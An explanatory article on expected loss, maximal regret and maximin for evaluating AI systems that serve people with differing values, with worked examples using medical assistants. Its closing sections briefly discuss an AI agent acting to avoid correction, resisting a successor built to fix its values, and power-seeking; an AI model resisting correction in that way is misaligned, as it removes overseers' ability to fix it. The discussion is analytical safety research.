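# Expected loss or worst-case regret: how to judge AI systems that serve people with different values

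## What are value weightings, expected loss and maximal regret?

Expected loss and maximal regret are two ways of scoring a choice. Statisticians developed both around the middle of the twentieth century for decisions where the facts were uncertain, and machine learning researchers now apply them to systems that serve people with different values. Expected loss is the average shortfall across the possible sets of values, weighted by how common or likely each set is. Maximal regret is the worst case, the most that anyone could have gained from another available system. An evaluator may prefer a different system depending on which measure they use.

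### Scores, weightings and utility

Suppose an AI assistant answers medical questions, and testers score it from 0 to 100 on two *objectives*, helpfulness and caution. The list V(s) gives the scores of a system s, with one number per objective. Assistant A has V(A) = (90, 40), so it is very helpful but not very careful. Assistant B has V(B) = (60, 50). Neither assistant scores higher on both objectives, so the scores alone don't determine which is better.

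People who use the assistant value its objectives differently. A nurse who checks every answer against a reference book may care mostly about helpfulness, while a parent alone at night with a sick child may care mostly about caution. A *value weighting*, written w, records how much a person cares about each objective, as a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one. With helpfulness listed first, the nurse's weighting might be (0.8, 0.2) and the parent's (0.2, 0.8). The set of all such lists is the *weight simplex*. It is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three, and each corner represents a person who cares about only one objective.

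*Scalarisation* means turning several scores into one number. The usual method is a weighted sum, which gives the *utility* of system s to someone with weighting w:

u(s, w) = w · V(s) = w₁V₁(s) + w₂V₂(s) + …

For the nurse, A is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 and B is worth 58. For the parent, A is worth 50 and B is worth 52.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula but with strictly positive weights, which leaves out the corners. It also warns against confusing objectives with people. A *stakeholder*, such as the nurse, is a person or group that the system's behaviour affects and whose values count in judging it. Stakeholders normally care about several objectives at once, and helpfulness is one such objective.

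Developers often fix one weighting in advance and train the system for it. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer must then guess both what people want and how the system will respond to the weights. For example, doubling the weight on a power plant's output does not double the output. They also argue that important decisions shouldn't be left to engineers in this way. But if w is left open, an evaluator needs another way to combine many utilities into one verdict.

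### Loss and regret

*Loss* is the shortfall from a fixed mark. Here the mark is a perfect score, so L(s, w) = 100 − u(s, w). *Regret* is the shortfall from the best system available to that particular stakeholder:

R(s, w) = max over s′ of u(s′, w) − u(s, w)

| | Nurse: loss | Nurse: regret | Parent: loss | Parent: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 20 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Assistant B | 42 | 22 | 48 | 0 |

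The parent loses about 50 points with either assistant, but almost none of that is regret, because no available assistant would do much better. Regret therefore depends on which alternatives count as available. Hayes and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot compute the full set of optimal solutions, so they suggest using a reference set instead, such as all the solutions that the compared algorithms found. A new release can then raise an old system's regret even if the old system's behavior hasn't changed.

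To average, one needs a *prior*, a probability distribution over value weightings that the evaluator fixes before judging any system. Suppose it puts 70% on the nurse's weighting and 30% on the parent's. *Expected loss* is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 29 for A and 43.8 for B. *Expected regret* is 0.6 for A and 15.4 for B. The gap between the assistants is 14.8 on both measures, and two lines of algebra show why:

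R(s, w) = L(s, w) − min over s′ of L(s′, w)

E[R(s, w)] = E[L(s, w)] − E[min over s′ of L(s′, w)]

The last term does not contain s, so it is the same for every system (28.4 in the example). Expected loss and expected regret therefore always rank systems in the same order.

The *maximal regret* of a system is the largest value of R(s, w) over all admitted weightings, and the *minimax regret* rule picks the system for which this is smallest. This rule can rank systems differently from a rule that minimises the largest loss, because regret subtracts a different amount from the loss at each weighting before the maximum is taken. If every weighting in the simplex is admitted, the largest loss is 60 under A and 50 under B, both borne by someone who cares only about caution, so minimising the largest loss picks B. (With losses measured from one fixed mark, this is the same rule as *maximin*, which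 picks the system whose lowest utility is highest.) The largest regret is 10 under A, for the same caution-only stakeholder, and 30 under B, for someone who cares only about helpfulness, so minimax regret picks A. Maximin follows the caution-only stakeholder's preference because that person does badly under both systems, even though the choice between them makes three times as much difference to the helpfulness-only stakeholder.

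Weighted sums also make both criteria easy to compute. The average of w · V(s) over the prior equals the average weighting times V(s), so only the mean of the prior matters. In the example the mean is (0.62, 0.38), which gives A a utility of 71 and hence the loss of 29 found above. This may be unwelcome, because a population in which everyone holds the weighting (0.5, 0.5) and a population split evenly between the two corners give every system the same expected loss. For maximal regret, R(s, w) is the largest of several expressions that are each linear in w, so it is convex in w and reaches its maximum at a corner of the simplex. Maximal regret over the whole simplex is therefore the largest gap between the system's score and the best score on any single objective. Both shortcuts assume that everyone gets the same fixed system, so they fail for a steerable system, which can be set to each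 user's weighting.

### What a distribution over weightings can mean

The figures 70% and 30% can describe quite different situations.

The probabilities assigned to different value weightings may be a forecast. For example, a clinic installs one assistant and expects seven of the next ten users to weigh things as the nurse does. Usage records can show that this forecast was wrong. Hayes and colleagues recommend averaging over a prior when different users will draw on a system over time, but add that the measure means little without a good prior.

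They may also be population shares. In that case the assistant affects everyone at once, and 70% of those people hold one weighting while 30% hold the other. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) review attempts to make language models reflect disagreement among people. They write a population's answers as a mixture in which each group counts by its share. (Their weights apply to groups, whereas w applies to objectives.) Using shares requires deciding whom to count. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a national average and an average for one age group are different targets, even when both come from the same survey.

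They give an invented example of what such a mixture can hide. Two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In one group 80% say yes, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall 50-50 split, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. The example is about predicted answers, but an average loss can similarly hide a badly served group.

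The figures may instead express confidence in contested moral views. A developer with no data on users might be 70% confident that helpfulness ought to carry a weight of 0.8, and 30% confident that caution ought to. Hayes and colleagues describe a similar formal idea that involves no moral theory. They explain that, with linear utility, planning for several objectives is mathematically the same as planning for a single "true objective" that the planner cannot see, where the weights are the planner's belief about which objective is the true one. In their setting no true objective exists, so no observation ever corrects that belief. Someone who thinks that moral questions have right answers would say that a true objective does exist, but would have to concede that usage records and censuses don't supply those answers either.

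Expected loss is calculated the same way in all these cases, so they are easy to confuse, but whether the calculation is equally fair in each is an ethical question. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, helps to keep the cases separate by distinguishing differences of taste between people from differences of judgment. People who hold different weightings differ in taste, while evaluators who put different priors on the same weightings differ in judgment, and more data may bring the evaluators closer to agreement. Savage remarked that statisticians seldom took differences of taste explicitly into account.

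### What a weighted sum leaves out

In a weighted sum, values trade off at a constant rate. For the nurse, one point of helpfulness makes up for the loss of four points of caution, however low caution already is. A constant rate is sometimes right, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of goods bought and sold on an open market, where prices are the weights. But many people don't trade off their values at a constant rate.

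Thresholds are one difficulty for value weightings. If we add an assistant C that scores 30 on helpfulness and 60 on caution, a hospital that rejects anything below 45 on caution and then takes the most helpful remaining assistant will pick B. No value weighting can reproduce this choice. B's scores are exactly halfway between those of A and C, so its utility is the average of theirs under every w, and it can tie for first place but never hold it alone. An evaluator who describes the hospital with the nearest weighting will record a preference that the hospital doesn't have.

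V(s) is usually an average over many conversations. Whether one averages the scores before or after computing utilities matters for a threshold, but not for a weighted sum. An assistant that scores 100 on caution in half its answers and 0 in the other half averages 50, which passes the hospital's test even though half its answers are dangerous. Hayes and colleagues would apply the utility function to single outcomes when a person gets only one, as a patient choosing a treatment does, and to averages when results accumulate, as with a daily commute.

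A veto is a threshold that a system must meet however well it does elsewhere. Wald (1950) allowed for something close to this in *Statistical Decision Functions*. He thought it might be desirable to cap one kind of error when errors are of completely different kinds, with some causing deaths and others only losing money. For the assistant, this could mean setting a maximum rate of harmful answers and using expected loss or maximal regret only to compare the systems that stay under it.

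Absolute priority is harder still to represent. A stakeholder might always prefer the more cautious system, however small the difference, and consider helpfulness only to break ties. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, cites this "lexicographic" ordering as one that no utility function can represent, linear or otherwise. At each level of caution, a more helpful system needs a higher utility than a less helpful one, so each level needs its own interval on the number line, and these intervals cannot overlap. Caution can take uncountably many values between 0 and 100, but the line has room for only countably many separate intervals. The problem is milder in practice, because a large enough weight on caution puts any finite list of systems in the right order, although adding another system may require a larger weight.

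Rodriguez-Soto also shows that some utility functions have no optimal policy (a rule for how a system acts in each situation), even in problems with finitely many states and actions. Regret then can't be measured from a best policy, only from a level that policies approach without reaching. This problem doesn't arise when comparing a handful of finished systems, because one of them always ranks first.

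Both criteria can still be used despite these limits. An evaluator can put a non-linear u into the definitions of regret, expected loss and maximal regret and leave the rest unchanged. But the shortcuts about means and corners then no longer hold in general, and someone has to find out what shape people's utilities have.

### Where the criteria come from

Both criteria go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. According to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*, his 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as cases of one general decision problem and defined loss, priors, rules that are best on average and minimax rules. Another University of St Andrews page notes that the influence of John von Neumann's 1928 work on games is disputed, though Savage thought it was probably large.

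In Wald's work, the unknown was a fact about the world. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a batch of goods without knowing what proportion is defective. If the inspector has a prior over that proportion, Wald regarded the rule with the lowest average *risk* as an optimal solution, where risk means expected loss including the cost of inspection. But he held that in many problems such a prior does not exist or nobody knows it. He thought it was then generally reasonable to use a *minimax* rule, which minimises the maximum risk. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule has the lowest average risk for one particular prior. This is the *least favourable* prior, the one that makes the lowest achievable average risk as high as possible.

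Wald's rule was based on risk itself. *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (Savage, 1951) introduced the version that measures the shortfall from the best available choice. Savage's book distinguishes "loss" from "negative income", and uses "loss" for what is now called regret. He later changed his mind about minimax rules, and in the 1971 preface to the book's second edition he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of the statistics he had once set out to justify.

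In multi-objective machine learning, the unknown became the user's utility function. Researchers had usually looked for the Pareto front, the set of systems that no rival matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Roijers, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers should instead start from what they know about the user's utility. Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) proposed two measures on that basis in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*. Hayes and colleagues describe the first as the expected utility that users get from a set of systems when each user picks the one that suits them best, and the second as the most utility that any user loses by having to choose from that set rather than from all the optimal systems. If the set contains only one system, these measures become the expected utility and the maximal regret defined above.

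Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated dam that must supply water without causing floods. At one stage of training, the solutions' expected utility under a uniform prior over weightings almost doubled. The hypervolume, an older measure of how large a region of possible scores the solutions dominate, rose by only 30%.

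## When do the two criteria choose different systems?

Expected loss and maximal regret tend to disagree when the system that suits most people serves a few of them badly, and a compromise system is also available. Suppose testers score three assistants on helpfulness and caution, this time from 0 to 1. Assistant A scores (1.0, 0.2), B scores (0.2, 1.0), and M, the compromise, scores (0.65, 0.65). If h is the weight that a stakeholder puts on helpfulness, caution gets 1 − h, and the utilities are

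u(A) = 0.2 + 0.8h

u(B) = 1 − 0.8h

u(M) = 0.65

Of the three systems, A is best for anyone with h above 0.5625, B for anyone with h below 0.4375, and M only for people in the narrow range in between.

### One population, two verdicts

Suppose 90% of users put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and the other 10% put a weight of 0.1 on it. The first group gets 0.92 from A, 0.28 from B and 0.65 from M. The second group gets 0.28 from A, 0.92 from B and 0.65 from M.

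| | Regret at h = 0.9 | Regret at h = 0.1 | Expected regret | Maximal regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.64 | 0 | 0.576 | 0.80 |
| M | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The last column covers every weighting from h = 0 to h = 1, so each assistant's figure there is higher than its regret at either h = 0.9 or h = 0.1. Expected regret picks A and minimax regret picks M. Users' average regret is 0.206 higher under M than under A, but A gives someone who cares only about caution 0.80 less than B would, whereas M gives them 0.35 less. The two criteria would still disagree if we counted only the two weightings that users actually hold, because the maximal regret would be 0.27 for M and 0.64 for both A and B.

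The two criteria choose different systems when either group makes up more than about 58% of users. Let p be the share of users with h = 0.9. A's expected regret is 0.64(1 − p), and M's is 0.27 whatever p is. The two are equal when 1 − p = 0.27/0.64, so the *break-even prior* between A and M is p ≈ 58%. By symmetry, B has lower expected regret than M when p is below about 42%, and both criteria choose M when p is between 42% and 58%. An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know p precisely. A has the lowest expected regret whether p is 75% or 95%, and an error matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a break-even point.

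An evaluator with no information about users might instead use a uniform prior, under which every h between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If each stakeholder got whichever assistant suited them best, the average utility would be

2 × [∫ from 0.5625 to 1 of (0.2 + 0.8h) dh + 0.65 × 0.0625] ≈ 0.803

A averages 0.6 and M averages 0.65, so their expected regrets are 0.203 and 0.153. M is therefore also the better choice on average here, although the average gives no extra weight to the worst case. This happens because the prior's mean, h = 0.5, is inside M's band.

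### The prior matters only through its mean

With weighted-sum utilities and one fixed system for everyone, only the mean of the prior affects the ranking, because the scores come outside the average:

E[w · V(s)] = E[w₁]V₁(s) + E[w₂]V₂(s) + … = E[w] · V(s)

In the 90/10 population, the mean weight on helpfulness is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A stakeholder with that weight would get 0.856 from A, 0.65 from M and 0.344 from B, and these values differ by the same amounts as the expected regrets in the table. If a share p of users are helpfulness-minded, the mean weight is 0.1 + 0.8p. A and M tie when the mean weight is 0.5625, so the break-even share is about 58%. This share also depends on how strongly people feel. If the helpfulness-minded users had h = 0.7 instead of 0.9, they would have to make up about 77% of the population before A overtook M.

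The same fact holds for systems that act over many steps. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a paper on learning what people want from their behaviour, proves that a policy maximises expected return under an uncertain reward function exactly when it is optimal for the average reward function. The proof swaps the order of two averages, one over reward functions and one over how events might unfold, and requires bounded returns.

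The mean doesn't determine how large the regrets are, though. All the priors below have a mean of h = 0.5:

| Prior | Best attainable average utility | Expected regret of A | Expected regret of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at h = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.803 | 0.203 | 0.153 |
| Half at each corner | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

M leads A by 0.05 in every population, even though nobody in the first could do better than M and everybody in the last could if each person had their own assistant. An evaluator who looks only at which system comes first would miss this difference. The second column also shows why the result fails for a steerable system. An assistant that could switch between A, B and M to suit each user would achieve the averages in that column, which vary widely even though the mean weighting is the same.

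### Why the largest regret is at a corner

Maximal regret depends on extreme weightings. Because regret is convex in w, its value at a mixture of weightings is never more than the same mixture of its values at those weightings. Every weighting is a mixture of the corners of the simplex, with the weights themselves as the proportions. If eᵢ is the corner where only objective i counts, then

R(s, w) ≤ w₁R(s, e₁) + w₂R(s, e₂) + … ≤ the largest R(s, eᵢ)

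So no weighting produces more regret than the worst corner. A matches the best score on helpfulness and falls 0.8 short on caution, while M falls 0.35 short on each, so the maximal regrets in the table are 0.8 for A and 0.35 for M.

A similar argument is common in machine learning, where the weights are the shares of groups in the data rather than the importance of objectives. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) trains models against the worst possible mixture of groups. Average loss is linear in the shares, so the worst mixture is always a single group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) uses the same fact to identify the group with the highest loss.

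The corner result makes maximal regret easy to compute, but the verdict may depend on a stakeholder who doesn't exist. Few people who ask medical questions care only about caution. An evaluator can leave out implausible weightings, and the largest regret then lies at an extreme point of the remaining set. Suppose she is sure that nobody gives helpfulness a weight below some floor f. For low values of f, A's maximal regret is 0.8 − 1.6f, while M's stays at 0.35 because the helpfulness-only stakeholder is still included. Once f passes about 0.28, minimax regret switches from M to A. Minimax regret needs no prior, but someone still has to decide which stakeholders are too extreme to count. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* describes a related problem, in which guarding against a very broad family of data distributions can produce overly pessimistic models built for implausible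 cases.

With more complicated constraints on the weights, the admitted set can have too many extreme points to list. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2012) instead build up a short list of reward functions that produce high regret. Their algorithm first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the reward functions on the list. It then searches the whole admitted set for the reward function under which that policy has the most regret. If that regret is larger than the maximum found in the first step, the algorithm adds the reward function to the list and repeats both steps. Otherwise it stops, and the user has a guarantee that no other policy would do better by more than the computed amount, whichever admitted reward function is correct.

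That guarantee covers only the policies in the comparison. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another, and that a small bound doesn't show that anyone has learned the person's weights accurately. With the three assistants, for example, an evaluator who knows that a user's h is above 0.5625 can offer A with zero regret, but she still can't tell whether h is 0.6 or 0.95.

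### Minimax regret as a reply to a prior

Minimax regret doesn't use a prior, but it often selects the system that an expected-loss evaluator would choose under a particular prior. This is Wald's result about least favourable priors, applied to regret instead of risk. The usual derivation uses a game in which the evaluator picks a system and a fictional opponent called Nature picks a prior to maximise expected regret. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that if this game has an equilibrium, Nature's prior is least favourable, and the evaluator's choice is a minimax choice that also maximises expected utility under that prior.

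*Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) describes a "guess-and-verify" method for finding such a prior. For the three assistants, a natural guess is to put half the probability on each corner. The expected regrets are then 0.40 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.35 for M, so M is the best reply. M's maximal regret is also 0.35, and this match confirms the guess:

- Every system's maximal regret is at least as large as its expected regret under the guessed prior, which is never below 0.35. No system can therefore beat M's maximal regret.
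- Under any other prior, M's expected regret is at most 0.35, since its regret is never higher than that for anybody. No prior can therefore force the evaluator to accept more than 0.35.

The even split is one of many least favourable priors here. M is still a best reply, with an expected regret of 0.35, under any prior that puts between 43.75% and 56.25% of the probability on the caution-only corner and the rest on the other one. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) proves a general version of this for decisions about whether to collect more data, showing that the minimax regret rule is optimal under every least favourable prior.

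Nature can always do at least as well with a prior that includes only people who care about a single objective, the corners of the simplex. Suppose a prior includes people with h = 0.9. If every ten of them are replaced with nine people who care only about helpfulness and one who cares only about caution, the mean weighting stays the same, and so does the ranking of the systems. Because regret is convex in the weighting, expected regret rises or stays the same. With n objectives, at most n points are therefore enough. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) finds a similar limit for picking the best of J treatments in a trial, where some least favourable prior has at most J points.

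One condition for the equivalence is that Nature can choose a prior over weightings, not just a single weighting. If Nature had to choose one weighting, the best available system at that weighting would have no regret, so Nature could never force regret above zero. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) encounters this problem when it moves from maximin to minimax regret, and explains that regret is not concave in the weights, so the minimax theorem that simplified the maximin version no longer applies. In the maximin version, utility is linear in the weights, so each system's expected utility under a prior equals its utility at the prior's mean weighting. For the three assistants, the single weighting h = 0.5 is enough to make M the best reply.

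The evaluator must also be able to randomise. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2022), in *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis*, state the classical theorem for problems with finitely many possible states, and note that it fails if randomised choices are ruled out. For example, if M is replaced with a weaker compromise M′ that scores (0.55, 0.55), minimax regret picks M′, because its maximal regret is 0.45, compared with 0.80 for A and B. No prior would pick M′, because either A or B has a weighted mean score of at least 0.6 under any weighting. A coin toss between A and B has expected scores of (0.6, 0.6), which beats M′ for every stakeholder and lowers the maximal regret to 0.40. That equals the lowest expected regret under the even prior, so the theorem holds again once the toss is allowed.

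This matters in practice because evaluators usually compare finished systems and pick one. When they do, minimax regret can select a system that nobody minimising expected loss would choose, whatever they believed about users. A developer could approximate the coin toss by sending each request to A or B at random, so that every user gets a mixture over time. Tossing the coin once for the whole release gives the same expected scores, but one of the two extreme stakeholders then has the full regret of 0.80.

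Infinite problems need further conditions to guarantee that the game has a single value. Duanmu and colleagues retell a counterexample in which Nature and a statistician each name a fraction from the list 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and whoever names the smaller one wins. A player who knows the other's strategy, even a randomised one, can name a fraction so small that it almost certainly wins, so the game has no single value. One set of sufficient conditions is that the space of states is compact (for a set like the weight simplex, this means closed and bounded) and that risk varies continuously over it. The weight simplex meets the first condition, and regret against a finite list of systems meets the second.

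Lim and Park stress that the least favourable prior depends on the criterion and the available options, and need not match what the decision maker believes. They suggest using it as a check, by asking whether it would be reasonable to act as if that prior were true. In the example, M has the lowest average loss only if the mean weight on helpfulness is between about 0.44 and 0.56. An evaluator whose records put the mean at 0.82 can't defend M as a choice for the typical user. She can still defend it as a guarantee that nobody will fall more than 0.35 short, but then she has to explain why that guarantee justifies an average loss of 0.206.

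### Why minimax regret is not maximin

Minimax regret and maximin both pick M from the three assistants. The lowest utility that anyone gets is 0.2 from A, 0.2 from B and 0.65 from M, so maximin picks M. The two rules differ in a simpler case with two stakeholders and two systems. System P gives the first stakeholder a utility of 0.9 and the second 0.2, and system Q gives each of them 0.3.

| | First stakeholder: utility | Second stakeholder: utility | Lowest utility | First stakeholder: regret | Second stakeholder: regret | Largest regret |
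|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Maximin picks Q, which takes 0.6 from the first stakeholder to give 0.1 to the second. Minimax regret picks P. The second stakeholder does badly under both systems, and minimax regret doesn't count against P a shortfall that Q would hardly reduce. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret for this reason. They argue that maximin leads to conservative policies because it prepares for the worst possible reward function, whereas regret penalises a policy under a given reward function only if some other policy would have done better under that same function. Someone who thinks that the worst-off person has a special claim could still prefer Q, since it does help that person a little. P's advantage would also shrink if a third system served the second stakeholder well, and the whole comparison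 assumes that 0.1 means the same for both people. (Averages depend on scale too, and Boutilier (2003) showed that decisions based on an average over utility functions are sensitive to how those functions are represented.)

For an evaluator with a single prior, expected loss and expected regret rank systems identically. Both favour P if people like the first stakeholder make up more than one in seven of the population. The worst-case rules differ because they correspond to different least favourable priors. For maximin, this prior puts all the probability on the second stakeholder, for whom Q is slightly better. For minimax regret, it puts one seventh on the first stakeholder and six sevenths on the second, which makes P and Q equally good on average. An evaluator who used this rule and could randomise would choose P six times out of seven, which would reduce the largest expected regret from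 0.1 to about 0.086.

The same problem arises when developers train models on data from several groups. Suppose that 30% of the yes-or-no labels for one group are wrong at random. No model can predict those labels with an expected error below 30%, so this group may have the highest loss even when there is nothing more to learn about it. A training method that minimises the highest loss will keep favouring this group over others whose results could still improve. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) discusses this weakness and credits Agarwal and Zhang (2022) with a method that minimises the largest regret instead. A regret-based method first subtracts from each group's loss the lowest loss that anyone could achieve for that group, as *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) explains.

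### What each criterion ignores

Expected regret ignores how losses are spread. In the 90/10 population, A causes no regret for nine users in ten and a regret of 0.64 for the tenth. A hypothetical fourth assistant that scored 0.856 on both objectives would cause every user a regret of 0.064, so its expected regret would be the same as A's. An evaluator who looks only at the average has no reason to prefer either one, even though A concentrates the whole loss on a minority and the fourth assistant spreads it so thinly that users might not notice.

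Maximal regret does not depend on how many people are affected. Suppose 1,000 of a million users have h = 0.1 and the rest have h = 0.9. Minimax regret still picks M over A. This makes each of the 1,000 people better off by 0.37, or 370 in total, and each of the other 999,000 worse off by 0.27, or 269,730 in total. Minimax regret would pick M even if the minority were a single person.

Maximal regret also depends only on the stakeholder who loses most. Suppose a new assistant N scores (0.65, 0.95), as helpful as M and far more cautious. The helpfulness-only stakeholder falls 0.35 short of A's score with either one, so M and N have the same maximal regret. The rule therefore ranks them equally, even though N is better for every stakeholder who cares about caution at all.

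## How can the losses of different stakeholders be put on one scale?

Judging systems by expected loss or maximal regret requires treating a loss of 0.1 as the same for every stakeholder. Suppose system a gives two stakeholders utilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and system b gives them 0.3 and 0.4. If the stakeholders count equally, a has the higher average utility. It also has the smaller maximal regret, because choosing a leaves the second stakeholder 0.2 worse off than b would, while choosing b leaves the first 0.3 worse off than a would. Doubling the second stakeholder's utilities doesn't change that person's preferences or choices, but it makes both criteria favor b.

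| | Average utility | Maximal regret | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, original units | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| b, original units | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a, second stakeholder doubled | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b, second stakeholder doubled | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both criteria switch from a to b when the multiplier passes 1.5. Maximin switches from b to a at the same point, because larger numbers make the second stakeholder look better off.

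### Why choices don't reveal the unit

People's choices don't show which multiplier is right. Economists usually derive a person's utilities from choices between gambles, which don't determine the unit or the zero point. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026), a paper on comparing outcomes in games, notes that standard payoff models don't supply a common unit. It classifies measures of social welfare by which changes of scale don't alter their rankings. Average utility and regret need a common unit but no common zero. For example, adding 0.3 to both of the second stakeholder's utilities raises the averages of a and b equally and leaves every regret unchanged. Maximin also needs a common zero, and the same addition would change its choice from b to a.

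Making each person's value weights sum to one is a convention, so it doesn't settle how to compare losses between people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* notes that multiplying all of a person's weights by the same positive number leaves their ranking of outcomes unchanged. It uses two conventions, one where the weights sum to one and one where their squares do. The choice is harmless for a single person, but it affects comparisons between people. Switching from the first convention to the second makes the utilities of someone who cares equally about two objectives 41% larger and doesn't change those of someone who cares about only one.

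If 85% of users care equally about both qualities and 15% care only about helpfulness, the ranking of the earlier assistants A = (1.0, 0.2) and M = (0.65, 0.65) depends on how each user's weights are scaled. When the weights sum to one, A has the higher average utility, 0.66 against 0.65. When their squares sum to one instead, M has the higher average, 0.879 against 0.871.

### Dividing by each stakeholder's range

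An evaluator can remove the arbitrary units by rescaling each stakeholder's utilities so that their best available system scores 1 and their worst scores 0. In the two-system example, this gives a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) whatever the original units were, so the systems tie under both criteria. Rescaling also discards any information about how strongly each person prefers one system to the other. If the original numbers did mean the same for both people, the first stakeholder had more to lose than the second, but the systems would still tie even if the second had only 0.0002 at stake. With two systems and no indifferent stakeholders, averaging the rescaled utilities amounts to a majority vote, and a system's maximal regret is 1 if even one person prefers the other system.

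The effect is just as strong with three assistants. If B = (0.2, 1.0) is also available, a user who cares equally about helpfulness and caution gets 0.60 from A, 0.60 from B and 0.65 from M. This user loses 0.05 under A, which is the full gap between their best and worst options, so the rescaled regret is 1. A user who cares only about caution loses 0.80 under A and also has a rescaled regret of 1.

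Some people would accept this as a principle of equal say, under which nobody's preferences count for more because they are stronger. The influence of bad options is harder to defend, because a developer could change the verdict by entering a system that nobody would choose. For example, a system c = (0.3, 0) is worse than a for both stakeholders, so adding it to a and b leaves every ordinary regret unchanged. But it widens the second stakeholder's range from 0.2 to 0.4. After rescaling, a = (1, 0.5) and b = (0, 1), and a now wins on both criteria. Adding (0, 0.2) instead would widen the first stakeholder's range and make b win.

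The evaluator must also decide which outcomes count as attainable. Suppose one resident wants as many parks as possible and another wants a single park near home. If the range covers only what a city council could build this year, one extra park is a large share of the first resident's range. If it covers what a far more capable system could build, the same park is a tiny fraction of that range, while the second resident's range hardly changes. The range also depends on when it is measured. If someone's main concern will be settled tomorrow, their range will be much narrower next week, so their remaining preferences would count for much more if the evaluator waited.

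### Proportional regret and Turner's theorem

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) looked for a unit-free measure of regret for agents whose designers are unsure of the right reward function. Multiplying every reward by ten turns a regret of 1 into a regret of 10, although the best policy stays the same. Dividing regret by the best attainable value solves this but makes the result depend on where zero is set. In the example, the first stakeholder loses half of 0.6 under b and the second loses half of 0.4 under a, so the systems tie. If we add 0.6 to both of the second stakeholder's utilities, that person loses only 20% under a, and a becomes the better choice.

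Turner's *proportional regret* divides by the gap between the best and worst attainable values:

proportional regret = (best value − value of the policy) / (best value − worst value)

Dividing a stakeholder's regret by the range of their possible losses gives a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the unit or zero point used to measure those losses. The division also means that trivial and serious losses are treated alike.

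Turner then proves that a policy that can't learn anything about the true reward function loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. Suppose the admitted reward functions include some R and a reversed version of it, −mR + k, where m is positive. Whatever is best under R is worst under the reversal, so a policy with a proportional regret of x under R has a proportional regret of 1 − x under the reversal. The larger of the two is at least one half. Turner gives the example of an agent that can move between two states, with one reward function for each state. The agent can do no better than alternate, which loses half the value under either function.

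The theorem assumes that the admitted set contains such a reversal, that policies differ in value under R, and that the policy can't depend on which reward function is true. Turner shows that the set contains such a reversal if it allows every assignment of rewards between two fixed bounds and the agent has a meaningful choice. Value weightings are more restrictive because they can't be negative, so nobody wants an assistant to be less helpful for its own sake. If A and B are the only assistants, the helpfulness-only and caution-only stakeholders are still exact opposites, and the bound applies. When M is also available, they are no longer exact opposites, and M's proportional regret never exceeds 0.35/0.8, or about 0.44.

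Later correction can also lower the bound. Suppose a supervisor can replace the agent's policy with the best one after t steps, and the agent can always return to its starting point within k steps. Turner proves that proportional regret is then at most 1 − γ^(t+k), where γ, the discount factor, is the weight given to a reward for each step it is delayed. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps in total, this is about 10%. Correction doesn't help if the agent's first move is irreversible. Turner calls perfect correction an optimistic assumption, since an agent may act to avoid correction.

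### Measuring from the status quo

A designer can measure each stakeholder's gain over the status quo, rather than their shortfall from the best option, and choose the system whose smallest gain is largest. For an AI agent that doesn't know which of several utility functions is right, each function would assign zero to the expected result of shutting down immediately. The agent would then act only if the action's expected utility was at least zero under every function being considered. This rule is maximin with the status quo as the zero point. It offers a guarantee that minimax regret doesn't, since a system with low regret can still leave someone worse off than before.

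The guarantee may leave the agent with no safe choice except shutting down. This happens if the admitted set contains both a utility function and its negative, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The guarantee also depends on the agent's information, so designers who know something the agent doesn't may expect a loss where it expects none. The status quo is hard to estimate because it includes whatever people would do without the agent, such as building a different AI system.

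A further worry is that the agent might resist correction if one of the utility functions in the set is wrong. Suppose it predicts that people will notice the mistake and build a successor without that function. The rule forbids the agent to stop them, or to get the mistaken values into the successor, as long as the successor's values are in the set. The status quo already includes people making this correction, so interfering would make the outcome worse by the successor's values. If the designers left those values out of the set, the rule does not protect the correction.

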